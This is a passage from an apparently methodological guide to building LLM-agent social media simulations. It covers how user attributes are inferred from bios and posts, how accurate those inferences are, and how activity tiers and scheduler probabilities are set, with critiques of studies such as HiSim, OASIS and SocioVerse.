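Such patterns still make elementary errors. In the most recent large study, *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026) searched 456,200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Users often identify themselves with tags such as "F29". The pattern matched "I'm 24" as a man aged 24, probably because "m 24" looks like the tag "M 24". A language model given the same posts made different mistakes and, in one case, labelled a writer male because of the phrase "my husband".

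Hou and colleagues kept a post only when the pattern and the model agreed on both age and gender, which left 119,063 posts. They then kept only users whose gender was the same in every post and whose calculated birth years differed by no more than one. Requiring the two methods to agree removes errors that only one of them makes, but not errors that both make. Neither this requirement nor the hand checks described here can detect a user who lied, since they test only whether the text states the trait.

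Patterns written for one platform may fail on another. In "My (F26) boyfriend", a common form on Reddit, the tag describes the writer, so the patterns in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) accept tags near "I" or "my". In "My boyfriend (M26)", however, the tag describes the boyfriend. Patterns also often exclude non-binary users entirely, however precise the labels are for everyone else. That study dropped all gender tags other than M and F because under 1 per cent of tagged users had them, and *Adolescence to Adulthood Online* (2026) notes that people express other gender identities in extremely diverse ways.

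Simulator builders rarely use patterns alone, mainly because patterns match few bios. Mou and colleagues, for instance, used a model only where strict patterns had found no match in the bio.

### Why people who state a trait differ from those who do not

Correct labels can still produce a biased sample, because users decide whether to state a trait. In Sloan and colleagues' data, 93.9 per cent of the users who gave an age were 35 or younger. In a face-to-face survey from the same period, nearly two thirds of British Twitter users were under 35. If both figures are right, younger users stated their age about eight times as often as older ones. Sloan and colleagues note that the survey may also have been unrepresentative. Misread ages are unlikely to explain such a large gap, because their check found only one error.

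Weighting can correct a sample's age distribution, but not the differences between people who state their age and people of the same age who don't. A 50-year-old may put her age in her bio because she is looking for a partner or is proud of running marathons at 50, and the same reason may affect what she posts and whom she follows. Weighting also can't make up for the absence of people who read but don't post.

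Groups also differ in which traits they choose to state. Among the accounts to which Gayo-Avello had assigned a gender, the words most typical of women's bios included "mom", "wife" and "daughter". Men's included "developer", "producer" and "photographer", although "husband" and "father" also ranked high. If that still holds, an occupation pattern will label a larger share of men than of women, and personas built from its output will include too few working women. Sam's bio gives both her job and her family role, so it would not reveal the problem.

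Among people who both posted and commented on the forum, Hou and colleagues compared users who had disclosed their age and gender with those who had not. Those who had disclosed them averaged 2.1 posts and 29 comments, against 1.6 and 26 for the others, and their comments were about 12 per cent longer. The team found no strong differences. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covers only how much people wrote, not what they thought. The method may also account for some of the difference in posts, because each additional post is another chance to disclose something.

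On Twitter the differences look larger. The users whom Wood-Doughty and colleagues labelled by ethnicity mentioned another user in about 60 per cent of their tweets, compared with 22 per cent in a random sample of a million accounts. They also posted less, at roughly 180 to 255 tweets a month depending on the group, compared with 739 in the random sample. Bots and spam in the random sample may explain part of this. If the rest is real, agents built only from self-describing users would direct a larger share of their posts at one another than the platform's users do, and this alone could change how a rumour spreads through the simulation.

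Wood-Doughty and colleagues also warn that if two labelled groups tweet differently, such as self-described Asian users and self-described white users, the cause may be a difference between the groups or a difference in who within each group chooses to mention ethnicity. They can't tell which from their data. A researcher who writes such differences into personas as group traits may therefore be describing the habits of people who put their ethnicity in a bio.

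Keeping the unlabelled accounts avoids building this selection into the simulation. Their personas leave out what the user never stated. Sam's record would list her job, child and football club from the bio, her gender as "woman" with "Mum" as the evidence, and her birth year from the dated post. It would list her party, ethnicity and home town as "unknown".

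## Inferring unstated attributes with models

Sam Ortiz's record is still missing party, ethnicity and home town, and many accounts are missing more. If a simulation needs these attributes, a researcher can have a model guess them from indirect evidence, such as the topics a user posts about or the words they choose. X's terms and European law restrict many such guesses, whichever method produces them.

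Researchers inferred unstated attributes long before language models could. They guessed gender by looking up first names in census lists (as Gayo-Avello did), age by running profile photos through image classifiers, and politics from the politicians and newspapers an account followed. Each method needed its own reference list or training examples and relied on one kind of clue, which was often missing or misleading. "Sam" may be short for Samantha or Samuel, a profile photo may show a dog, and some people follow politicians they dislike. A language model can read the bio and posts together and return a label for any attribute the researcher names.

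### Prompting for an age

Jin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, built a simulator that writes a user's tweets from a profile and a memory of past events. To fill in the age, they give a language model the user's dated tweets and tell it to work out how old the user was on 1 January 2021, with an explanation. Their worked example is a user who wrote "I'm 21" in 2013:

21 + (2020 − 2013) = 28

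The sum uses 2020 because hardly anyone has had that year's birthday by 1 January 2021. Sam wrote "41 today" on 3 May 2024, so in a simulation set on 1 January 2027 she is

41 + (2026 − 2024) = 43

Adding the three years between 2024 and 2027 to her age in 2024 would give 44, four months before she reaches that age. In a simulation set in June 2027, 44 would be correct.

Sam's post is unusually helpful because it gives her birthday. A user who wrote only "I'm 21" in June 2013 could have been born in 1991 or 1992, and so could be 29 or 28 on 1 January 2021. The account's record should keep both birth years. It is safer to have the model find the sentence and its date and have ordinary code do the subtraction, because code does it the same way every time.

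In Sam's case, the model only extracts an age she stated. The same prompt would also let it estimate the age of someone who complains about exam revision or mentions grandchildren. Both answers come back as a number, although one is stated and the other inferred. A researcher can distinguish them by requiring the model to return the exact words it used and mark whether they state the trait or only suggest it. Code can then check that the quoted words appear in the account record.

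Jin and colleagues tell the model to answer "None" if the tweets do not reveal an age. But they also require an integer, and their output format allows nothing else, so a model that follows it strictly has to produce a number. Their prompts for marital status and work status avoid this problem by including "unknown" as an option. For occupation, they allow an answer only if the bio explicitly uses terms from the field, such as "ICU nurse". For personality, the only choices are low, medium and high, so the model cannot abstain on the attribute for which posts offer the least direct evidence.

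### Forcing an answer or accepting "unknown"

*AI-Press* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) simulates readers' comments on a news article before publication, using a pool of nearly 10,000 Twitter users. A language model assigns each user an age group, gender, income, education, employment status and ideology. The prompt forbids null answers for any attribute and suggests inferring gender from interests and lifestyle, income from spending habits, and education from vocabulary and sentence structure.

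If Sam's bio did not include the word "Mum", a model might infer from her interest in football that she is a man, or from her job that she is a woman, depending on which stereotype it gave more weight. Relying on stereotypes also makes some results circular. If a model labels football fans as men, a simulation in which men are more interested in sports news partly reflects that labelling rule.

Sam would have to be labeled liberal, moderate or conservative, although she never mentions politics. Even "moderate" is a claim about her views, and people who keep politics off their accounts can hold strong opinions. AI-Press then gives the agent its gender, age and ideology in the second person, so the agent receives a forced guess as an instruction.

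Liu and colleagues also used the prompt to label people who had commented on three *New York Times* articles and checked the labels by hand, but they report no error rate. A hand check can catch a misread comment, but a person reading the same comments has no more information about the writer's income than the model had.

For *Polarization by Default*, a study of which posts language models recommend, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral v0.2, to infer the gender, politics and ethnic-minority status of 279 Twitter users. Each model read the user's bio, if there was one, and up to 20 recent posts. The prompt allowed only explicit or strongly implied evidence and told the model to answer "unknown" otherwise. If the two models did not return the same label, the attribute became "unknown". The team allowed up to three rounds, with 15 more posts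 in each.

This procedure gave a gender for 86 per cent of users, a political leaning for 63 per cent and a minority status for 52 per cent. It abstained for the rest, most often on the traits that people mention least. AI-Press would have returned an answer for everyone.

Users labelled "unknown" are not a random subset. When Pagan and colleagues had models recommend posts from their text alone, users of unknown politics wrote a share of the recommended posts that was five percentage points lower than their share of the pool. These users evidently write about different things or in a different way, so dropping them would change what users discuss on a simulated platform.

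Models can still assign unsupported labels when they are allowed to answer "unknown". Of the posts in the pool, 5 per cent came from authors labelled as belonging to an ethnic minority, 47 per cent from authors labelled as not belonging to one, and 48 per cent from authors labelled "unknown". People sometimes mention that they belong to a minority, but they rarely mention that they do not. The model may therefore have labelled many authors "no" only because they did not mention belonging to a minority, when it should have labelled them "unknown".

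### Why agreement is not accuracy

The two models' average agreement was 0.789 with bios and 0.703 without them. The 0.789 probably includes cases where both answered "unknown", since the models gave the same actual label for only about two thirds of the attributes. Bios plausibly also made the labels more accurate, because some state the trait outright. But Pagan and colleagues had no answers from the users, so they could not measure accuracy.

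Two models can agree more often while the labels they agree on are less accurate. Suppose each model chooses between two labels and is right 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in 64 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 4 per cent, so they agree in 68 per cent. Of the labels they agree on, 94 per cent (64/68) are correct. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree every time, but only 80 per cent of the agreed labels are correct.

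Language models learn from overlapping text, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. For example, two models may both wrongly label a nurse as a Labour voter.

For SocioVerse, Zhang and colleagues checked models' labels against human ones. Three large models labelled a subset of users, and the majority vote decided each label. Seven professional annotators then labelled users without seeing the models' answers, with at least two annotators for each user. On X, the majority vote matched the annotators 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for GPT-4o alone. On RedNote, the majority vote matched them 84.9 per cent of the time, compared with 84.6 per cent for the Chinese model Qwen2.5 alone and 72.3 per cent for GPT-4o. A model that labels users well from English posts therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on Chinese ones.

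Having three large models read all 30 million X posts in the pool would have been expensive, so Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 labelled users from each platform. Each classifier is a much smaller model that predicts one attribute. The classifiers then labelled the rest of the pool, with the following accuracy on test users.

| Attribute | X | RedNote |
|---|---|---|
| Age group | 90.2% | 92.5% |
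| Gender | 87.5% | 92.6% |
| Education | not trained | 95.4% |
| Party | 84.9% | not trained |
| Ideology | 81.0% | not trained |
| Race | 77.9% | not trained |
| Spending level | not trained | 74.9% |

The classifiers behind these figures learned from the large models' majority votes, and the test labels appear to come from the same source. If so, the 95.4 per cent for education measures how often a small model agrees with the majority vote of three large ones, not how often its labels are correct. Errors from the two steps also compound. If the majority vote matches human readers on party as often as it does overall, a party label from the classifier would match them about 81 per cent of the time (0.849 × 0.956). The human readers were also judging strangers from their posts, and no stage of the process includes a user's own answer.

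A classifier also normally returns one of the classes it was trained on, however weak the evidence. Sam is British and never mentions politics, but a classifier trained on American parties would still assign her one of those parties unless the researcher set a minimum confidence.

### Patterns first, then a model

In HiSim, Mou and colleagues first search each bio for gender, political leaning and account type with strict regular expressions, then use GPT-3.5 to infer whatever the expressions did not find. This order makes sense because a strict expression is usually right when it matches, and each match saves a call to the model.

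The age pattern from the earlier example matched 300 of 1,000 bios and read 285 of them correctly. Suppose a model labels the other 700 and is right 80 per cent of the time. The cascade then produces

285 + (0.80 × 700) = 285 + 560 = 845 correct labels

That is 84.5 per cent of all accounts. The 80 per cent is an assumption, because Mou and colleagues give no accuracy for the attributes their cascade fills in. They did check by hand how well GPT-3.5 labelled the stance and content of tweets, and it matched a human reader in over 90 per cent of cases. But while a tweet contains most of the evidence for its own stance, it may contain none about its writer's politics.

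The average of 84.5 per cent also combines two very different tasks, reading stated ages and guessing unstated ones. In the earlier example, 380 of the 1,000 bios stated an age, so at least 80 of the 700 that the pattern missed state one in another form, such as "forty-one". A good model should read nearly all of those correctly. It has to guess the other 600 or so, and its accuracy on them must be lower than the average. If the model may abstain, it might label only 300 of the 700 and get 270 right. The cascade would then label 60 per cent of accounts instead of all of them, but 92.5 per cent of its labels (555 of 600) would be correct.

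Patterns, prompted models and trained classifiers differ in more than accuracy.

| | Regular expressions | Prompted language model | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing per account | High, because a large model reads every post | Thousands of labelled users first, then little per account |
| Coverage | Only traits stated in the expected words | As high as the prompt allows | Every account, unless there is a confidence cut-off |
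| Evidence for a label | The matched words | A quotation that code can look up | A probability without a reason |
| Typical error | Reads a joke, a negation or somebody else's trait as the user's own | Gives the user a trait typical of people like them | Repeats the errors of the models that labelled its training data |

The last row matters most for personas. Anyone reading the output will notice if a pattern gives Sam the age of her six-year-old, but if a model wrongly labels her a Labour voter, the error is plausible and nothing in the persona reveals it. Plausible errors also tend to point in the same direction. If a model labels every nurse a Labour voter, the simulated nurses will look more politically alike than real nurses are, however many accounts the researcher adds.

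Readers can't tell which method in a cascade produced each label unless the researcher records it. HiSim's profile template has one line for gender and one for political leaning, with no indication of whether a pattern or GPT-3.5 supplied the value. Recording the method in an extra column of the data file would take little effort and would let the researcher rerun the simulation without the guessed labels.

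### Comparing guesses with users' own answers

Survey respondents who shared their account names provide a much better test. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave web-searching models only a Twitter username and a list of possible answers. The usernames came from a 2018 international survey in which participants reported their age, gender, social class and politics. Of the 1,901 accounts, 1,384 were still accessible. The table gives the share of correct answers for the prompt that worked best overall, with the range across six versions of the prompt in brackets.

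| Attribute | Number of options | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 4 | 72% (58–83) | 90% (69–90) |
| Gender | 2 | 78% (60–78) | 79% (59–79) |
| Social class | 3 | 88% (76–90) | 65% (18–65) |
| Politics | 3 | 59% (34–59) | 42% (22–42) |

Alizadeh and colleagues say most of these scores are better than random guessing, but a fairer comparison is with giving everyone the most common answer. The age group "adult" ran from 25 to 64, and the median age in the original survey sample was 33, so most participants were probably in that group. The team merged lower-middle, middle and upper-middle class into one option. Always answering "adult" and "middle class" might score about as well as the models did. For politics, the team merged everyone between strongly liberal and strongly conservative into "moderate". If more than half of the participants were in that group, always answering "moderate"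 would beat o3.

The results depended heavily on the prompt. For the same people, o3's accuracy on social class ranged from 18 to 65 per cent, depending on how the researchers phrased the question and whether they gave a username or a link. A researcher who tries one prompt and finds the output convincing does not know where in such a range its accuracy falls.

Some error rates differed between groups. GPT-4o identified conservatives' politics significantly less often than that of liberals and moderates, and o3 recognised men's gender more reliably than women's. Neither model's accuracy on age or class differed significantly between men and women. A simulation that used GPT-4o's political labels would include some real conservatives as moderates or liberals. The conservatives it labelled correctly might be those who post most openly about politics, which would make simulated conservatives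 more outspoken than real ones.

Alizadeh and colleagues also ran an experiment with 48 invented Twitter users, one for each combination of four age groups, two genders, two political leanings and three social classes. GPT-4o wrote the posts, and research assistants published 30 on each account. X suspended 21 accounts, leaving 27 for the analysis. GPT-4o and o3 identified gender correctly in 93 per cent of cases, but this is less impressive because a model had written the posts to reflect the assigned gender. The same models scored 48 and 52 per cent on political leaning, no better than chance with two options. An open model, Llama-3-8B-Web, labelled none of the accounts as female.

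The models also answered for the suspended accounts, where only the name and profile picture were visible. Their accuracy on gender did not differ significantly from their accuracy on working accounts, which suggests that they relied largely on names even when posts were available, much as the older classifiers did. The same comparison is of little use for politics, because accuracy was close to chance even on working accounts. All these differences are uncertain because there were so few accounts. The models never declined to answer, but the prompts listed the permitted answers and did not include an option to decline.

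GPT-4o and o3 are old by now, and newer models probably make better use of long posting histories. However, even a better model cannot infer Sam's party from posts that contain no evidence of it. At most, it can detect that the evidence is missing.

### How models invent attributes

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested whether newer models limit their claims to what the evidence supports. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three facts about each of 150 fictional people. The models then did six writing tasks, such as drafting a dating profile, choosing a birthday present or describing the person's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the 143,616 claims in the answers by how well the three facts supported them. On a sample of 400 claims, it agreed with a human reader about whether a claim was supported 95 per cent of the time.

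Between 35 and 49 per cent of each model's claims lacked adequate support. On average, 31 per cent were invented and another 10.5 per cent relied on stereotypes about the person's job or group. The researchers counted even correct guesses as unsupported if the model had no adequate evidence for them.

These tests evaluated personal assistants, not models reading social-media accounts. An account with hundreds of posts contains far more than three facts, but many bios, including Sam's, contain three or fewer.

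The share of unsupported claims depended heavily on the task. It was 58 per cent when the models described someone's home and 27 per cent when they chose a present, for which a stated hobby is often enough. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer and link each inference to evidence, the judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 per cent of the inferences incorrect. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily incorrect, but that difference in definition alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap. Models invent less when they must show their evidence than when they must produce a lively description, which is another reason to settle the attributes before anyone writes the persona.

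Models' checks of their own claims are of limited use. Qwen3-8B flagged 13 per cent of its own claims as unsupported, whereas the judge flagged 49 per cent. Kimi K2.5 flagged 58 per cent of its own, against the judge's 43 per cent. Across the 12 models, those that flagged fewer of their own claims tended to make more unsupported ones, although with so few models the trend could be due to chance. A low self-flagging rate is not a good reason to choose a model. Within a single model, the self-checks helped identify the worse answers, so researchers can use them to decide which profiles a person should read first.

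Unsupported attributes can also build up when a model keeps updating a profile. In a small trial with two fictional users and eight rounds of conversation, GPT-5.5's profiles grew to an average of 125 inferred attributes. One profile still described an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user had mentioned visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The prompt encouraged models to keep earlier entries, so the trial probably overstates the problem. Even so, a researcher who collects new posts should infer the attributes again from the whole record instead of adding to an old profile.

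### Why rare groups suffer most

Even a fairly accurate model can give mostly wrong labels for a small group. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are over 65. A model detects 80 per cent of them and wrongly labels 10 per cent of everyone else as over 65:

- correct labels: 0.80 × 100 = 80
- wrong labels: 0.10 × 900 = 90

The model labels 170 users, or 17 per cent, as over 65, when the true share is 10 per cent. Only 80 of the 170, or 47 per cent, are over 65. The wrong labels outnumber the correct ones because users outside this age group outnumber those in it nine to one. With the same error rates, these results depend heavily on the size of the group.

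| True share of the group | Share the model labels as members | Share of those labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 89% |
| 10% | 17% | 47% |
| 2% | 11.4% | 14% |

The failure is easy to miss in the overall accuracy. When 10 per cent of the 1,000 users are over 65, the model classifies 890 of them all correctly, but a program that never labelled anyone as over 65 would classify 900 correctly.

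A routine hand check can miss the problem too. Among 200 randomly chosen labels, only about 34 would be "over 65". If 16 of those were correct, the true precision for the group could be between about 31 and 63 per cent. The researcher should draw a separate sample for each label, large enough to estimate its precision.

Weighting the accounts to match a census then makes things worse. The sample started with the right share of over-65s, 10 per cent, but the model labelled 17 per cent of accounts as over 65, so weighting to the census target shrinks the labelled group. After weighting, real over-65s make up 6.9 per cent of the simulated population (4.7 per cent correctly labelled and 2.2 per cent missed by the model), although the table of totals shows a perfect match.

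If the researcher knows the two error rates, simple arithmetic recovers the group's true size:

true share = (labelled share − false-label rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-label rate)

Here that gives (17 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10), or 10 per cent. The correction helps estimate how many over-65s use a platform, but building personas also requires knowing which 80 of the 170 labels are right, and the correction does not show this. More than half of the agents told to act as over-65s would be based on younger people's records, and their simulated behaviour would mix those people's habits with whatever the model associates with old age.

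### When to leave an attribute out

An inferred attribute should go into a persona only if the simulation needs it, the platform's rules and the law allow it, the model can quote evidence for it from the account, and the label is correct often enough. How often is enough depends on what a wrong line costs. Let *p* be the precision for that particular label, *g* the gain from a correct line and *h* the harm from a wrong one. Including the line is worthwhile on average if

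*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *h*, or equivalently *p* > *h* ÷ (*g* + *h*)

Precision must exceed 50 per cent if a wrong line does as much harm as a correct one does good, and 75 per cent if it does three times as much harm. The over-65 label meets neither threshold. Nobody can measure the benefit *g* or the harm *h* exactly, but choosing the threshold before seeing the labels stops a researcher from lowering it to keep a convenient attribute. A high threshold suits any trait that the study will compare between groups, because wrong labels for that trait change the result directly.

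Researchers should measure the model's precision on people who have reported the trait themselves, such as survey participants who agreed to share their accounts. Users who state the trait in their bio are a weaker test, even if the researcher hides that statement from the model, because they probably also mention the trait in their posts more often than other users do.

Leaving an attribute out may do little harm. In one of Jin and colleagues' comparisons, agents given only a structured profile wrote tweets slightly less similar to the users' real ones than agents given no personal information (0.710 against 0.716 on the study's similarity score). The difference is tiny and the profiles contained more than demographics, but the result gives no reason to infer every missing attribute.

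Sam's ethnicity and party stay blank because the model cannot quote any text that supports "Hispanic" or "votes Labour". It could quote "Leeds United" as evidence for her home town, but the researcher would then have to find out what share of the club's fans on the platform live in Leeds, and leave the town blank if that share fell below the threshold.

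## Turning post and follower counts into activity and influence tiers

Sam Ortiz's record also contains two numbers that nobody has to guess, 38 posts in 30 days and 240 followers. The post count means little until a researcher compares it with other users' counts. A few accounts write a large part of what appears on a platform. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) measured this imbalance on the technology forum of Voat, a defunct site modelled on Reddit, in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*. In a typical 30-day window, the most active 1 per cent of users started 30.4 per cent of the threads. An average window had about 590 users and 570 threads, so roughly six people started 170 of them.

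Suppose the ten accounts in the sample wrote 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 6, 9, 38, 120 and 900 posts in 30 days. One account wrote 83 per cent of the 1,082 posts. The mean is 108 posts and the median is 5, so Sam's 38 posts are about a third of the mean and nearly eight times the median.

Simulators usually replace post and follower counts with an *activity tier*, such as low, medium or high. A language model interprets words more reliably than bare counts, and a researcher can write one instruction per tier instead of one per user. Tiers also help researchers decide which users are worth the cost of running a language model.

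### Three uneven tiers

The tiers in HiSim come from a simulator of film viewers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Generative Agents in Recommendation*, built Agent4Rec to test recommender systems, the programs that choose which films or products to show a user. Its 1,000 agents imitate people who rated films on the website MovieLens. Each agent's persona contains a summary of the user's tastes and three traits computed from the ratings:

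- *Activity* is the number of items the user has rated.
- *Conformity* is the average squared difference between the user's rating of an item and everyone's average rating of it. A user who gives 5, 2 and 4 to three films that all average 4 scores (1 + 4 + 0) ÷ 3, or 1.67. A higher score means less conformity.
- *Diversity* is the number of different genres among the items the user has rated.

Because many users are only lightly active and a few are very active, Zhang and colleagues divided users into "three uneven tiers" on each trait and gave all agents in a tier the same wording. One agent calls itself an "Occasional Viewer". The activity tier affects whether an agent looks at another page of recommendations after finishing one.

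Mou and colleagues adapted the scheme to Twitter for HiSim. They rank users by number of tweets and label the lowest 60 per cent "not active", the next 30 per cent "moderately active" and the top 10 per cent highly active. They assign *influence tiers* by follower count, using the same 6:3:1 ratio.

In the ten-account sample, the accounts with 0 to 6 posts are therefore "not active", those with 9, 38 and 120 are "moderately active", and the one with 900 is "highly active". Sam, who posts about once a day, has the same label as people who post about twice a week and four times a day. The accounts with 6 and 9 posts have different labels, although they hardly differ in activity.

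Sam's label also depends on who else is in the sample. Suppose a researcher studying a protest movement collects her account with those of nine activists, and the ten counts are 20, 38, 55, 90, 130, 200, 310, 450, 700 and 1,500. Sam now ranks second from the bottom, so her persona describes her as "not active", although her behaviour has not changed.

HiSim may have this problem, since it gives personas only to 300 users whom the team chose for being influential or active. Mou and colleagues do not say whether they ranked these users against each other or against all 1,000 participants. If they ranked them against each other, 180 of the most prominent people in the movement would be labeled "not active".

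### Ranks or fixed thresholds

Researchers can instead choose the cut-offs in advance. Yang and colleagues, for example, define core users of X as those with more than 1,000 followers, regardless of who else is in the sample. For activity, a researcher might call fewer than five posts in 30 days low, five to 60 medium, and more than 60 (over two a day) high.

| Posts in 30 days | Tier by rank, 6:3:1 | Tier by fixed threshold |
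|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 2, 4 | Not active | Low |
| 6 | Not active | Medium |
| 9, 38 (Sam) | Moderately active | Medium |
| 120 | Moderately active | High |
| 900 | Highly active | High |

With fixed thresholds, Sam stays in the medium tier in the activist sample too, so the researcher can compare the two simulations. But a tier may be empty, as the low tier would be among the activists, and a threshold chosen for X may make no sense on a forum where people post once a month. Ranking users always fills every tier, but it can separate users with the same count. If the account with 9 posts had written 6, it would tie with another account at the boundary, and the sorting program would have to put one in each tier.

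Weighting the sample to match a census also changes the 6:3:1 ratio. In the earlier example, Sam's account had a weight of 2.76 and no account had a weight below 0.44. The three "moderately active" accounts, including Sam's, would make up at least 36 per cent of the agents (2.76 + 0.44 + 0.44 = 3.64 out of ten) instead of 30 per cent. A researcher who wants the ratio to hold in the simulated population has to rank the accounts after weighting them.

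Both methods need counts from the same period. The total on a user's profile page covers the whole life of the account, so someone who wrote 4,000 posts in ten years outranks someone who wrote 900 last month. Dividing posts by days gives a rate. The researcher should keep that rate in the record even if the persona contains only a tier, because it is needed to work out how often the scheduler should activate the agent.

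### Communication roles and core users

Two users who post equally often can do very different things, such as starting arguments or passing on other people's. Mou and colleagues therefore add a *communication role* to each persona, using a scheme from the public-relations firm Edelman. An idea starter posts original content. An amplifier gathers other people's ideas and likes to be first to share them, while a curator questions, supports or dismisses them. A commentator joins in on subjects they feel strongly about, and a viewer mostly reads. The researchers calculated each user's role from published metrics and described it in the persona. The prompt they print for a #MeToo activist combines phrases from the amplifier and curator roles.

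To test whether these additions help, Mou and colleagues gave agents real situations from three movements and compared each agent's choice between posting and retweeting with the user's own. They then repeated the test without the activity and influence tiers, and again without the roles.

| Movement | Full persona | Without tiers | Without role | Always answering "retweet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
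| #MeToo | 73.1% | 70.2% | 70.1% | 80.9% |
| Overturning of Roe v. Wade | 66.7% | 64.0% | 61.1% | 93.5% |
| Black Lives Matter | 78.0% | 75.7% | 77.3% | 91.3% |

Removing either part lowered performance by up to 5.6 percentage points. The last column gives a baseline for comparison, calculated from the numbers of posts and retweets in the test data. Most of the users' actions were retweets, so a program that always answered "retweet" would have been right more often than any of the agents. On a score that counts both actions equally, the full personas scored higher than that program for #MeToo and Black Lives Matter but not for Roe v. Wade. The test also provides little evidence about activity in the ordinary sense, because it measured which action an agent chose and not how often it acted.

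HiSim uses activity and influence again to choose its 300 core users, who are played by language models. For each event, the team took the 100 participants whose tweets were retweeted most, then added 200 frequent posters from those users' networks. The other 700 users, drawn at random from people who tweeted during the event, are ordinary users. They have no personas and write nothing. The simulator stores only an attitude for each of them, between −1 (opposed) and 1 (in favour), and updates it with a formula.

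Mou and colleagues tried five formulas. In the simplest, known as bounded confidence, a user moves towards a message only if it is close enough to the user's present view:

change in attitude = *α* × (message − attitude), if the two differ by less than *ε*; otherwise 0

For #MeToo, the best-fitting values were *α* = 0.10 and *ε* = 0.30. A user at 0.2 who sees a message at 0.4 moves by 0.10 × 0.2, to 0.22. A message at 0.9 is too far away to affect them. When a core user posts, a language model labels the post's stance and another program scores its strength, which produces a number for the formula.

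This arrangement makes large simulations affordable. Simulating an event cost 20 to 30 dollars, and adding ordinary users hardly increased the running time. The simulations also tracked real average opinion over time more closely than formulas alone in all 15 comparisons (five formulas for each of three movements). But in eight of the 15, they were less accurate about how far average opinion lay from neutral. Mou and colleagues attribute this kind of error to language models' tendency to take clear stances.

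In HiSim, influence also runs only from core users to ordinary users, and a ranking by retweets and tweet frequency determines which group a user is in. Core users never see anything from ordinary users, because the team considered ordinary users' effect on them slight. The simulation therefore cannot show a movement that begins among ordinary users and spreads to core users.

### A label in the persona or a rate in the scheduler

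A simulator can represent a user's activity as a tier in the persona or as a rate in the scheduler. A tier such as "not active" is supposed to make the model act less, while a lower rate means that a quiet user's model receives fewer prompts.

HiSim relies on the persona to control how often an agent posts. It prompts every core user in each of 14 rounds, so an agent labelled "not active" posts less only if the model repeatedly selects the option to do nothing.

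In *Do LLMs Play Dice?*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can follow such an instruction. They told nine models that a user's activity level was 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 on a scale up to 1. The models had to say how long the user browsed, how often they visited and how many posts they wrote in a day, and then list yes or no for liking, reposting and commenting on 100 posts. A trial counted as a success if the measure rose with each increase in activity level.

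Most success rates were below 30 per cent, and four models averaged slightly more than 10 per cent. Three different numbers in random order are ascending one time in six, or 17 per cent, so many of the models did little better than chance. Some also reported a share of likes that did not match the list they had just written. Letting the models write code did not help, because most of the programs produced random numbers regardless of the activity level.

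The nine models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, are now old, and a current model probably follows the numbers better. With a scheduler, though, the model doesn't have to follow them. The scheduler draws a random number for each agent at each step and prompts the model only if the draw is below that agent's probability.

The probability has to allow for turns in which the agent posts nothing. If a simulation has one step per hour, 30 days contain 720 steps, and Sam's 38 posts amount to 38 ÷ 720, or 0.053 posts per step. Then

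activation probability = posts per step ÷ share of turns in which the agent posts

If a trial run shows that Sam's agent posts in one turn out of five, the scheduler should activate it with probability 0.053 ÷ 0.2, or 0.26. The agent will then get about 190 turns and write about 38 posts. If the scheduler used 0.053 directly, the agent would write about eight.

Using both a scheduler and an activity tier in the persona can count the same trait twice. If the scheduler gives a quiet user few turns and the persona also describes the user as "not active", the agent may stay silent in most of those turns. A researcher who uses a scheduler can leave the activity tier out of the persona, or keep it and measure the posting share.

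### The hourly formula in OASIS

OASIS gives its scheduler 24 probabilities for each user, one for each hour of the day. Yang and colleagues calculate them from real posts:

*P* = the user's count in that hour ÷ the highest count of any user in that hour

A user who wrote three posts between 8 and 9 p.m., when the busiest user wrote 60, gets an activity probability of 3 ÷ 60, or 0.05, for that hour. If the only user active between 4 and 5 a.m. posted once, that user gets 1 ÷ 1, or 1. One OASIS step lasts three minutes, so an hour has 20. If the scheduler draws at every step, the evening user gets about one turn in the hour and the 4 a.m. user gets 20, despite writing a third as many posts.

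This happens because the formula compares users within an hour without accounting for how busy that hour is. It preserves the order of users at 8 p.m. but can make the middle of the night as busy as the evening. A single account can also change the probabilities greatly. If the user with 60 posts is a bot and the next busiest person wrote six, removing the bot raises the evening user's probability from 0.05 to 0.5. In an hour when nobody posted, the formula divides zero by zero, so a program needs a separate rule for that case.

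The counts are also small because, to limit the cost of data, Yang and colleagues collected posts from only three days and only certain hours, for example from one hour before the time of day when the studied post appeared to two hours after. That window roughly covers the 150 minutes that each simulation replays, but it includes each hour at most three times per user. Someone who posts every other evening could easily have a count of zero and never get a turn in the simulation.

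Dividing a user's post count by time instead of by the busiest user's count avoids most of these problems. Three posts in the same hour of the day over three days average one post per hour, or 1/20 = 0.05 per step. One post in that hour over three days averages 1/60, or 0.017, per step. The evening user keeps the same value, and the 4 a.m. user falls from 1 to 0.017. These are posts per step, so the researcher still has to divide them by the share of turns in which the agent posts.

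Yang and colleagues tested the hourly probabilities with an *ablation*, a rerun of the simulation with that feature removed. They simulated the spread of 28 real posts with every probability set to 1, so that every agent acted at every three-minute step. The results were further from the real spread, and they concluded that activity data from real users are essential. The comparison supports a weaker claim, that agents should not all act at every step. A flat probability equal to the average of the real ones would also have made the agents act less often. Testing the real probabilities against that flat one would show whether it matters which users are active at which hours.

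### Drawing activity from a distribution

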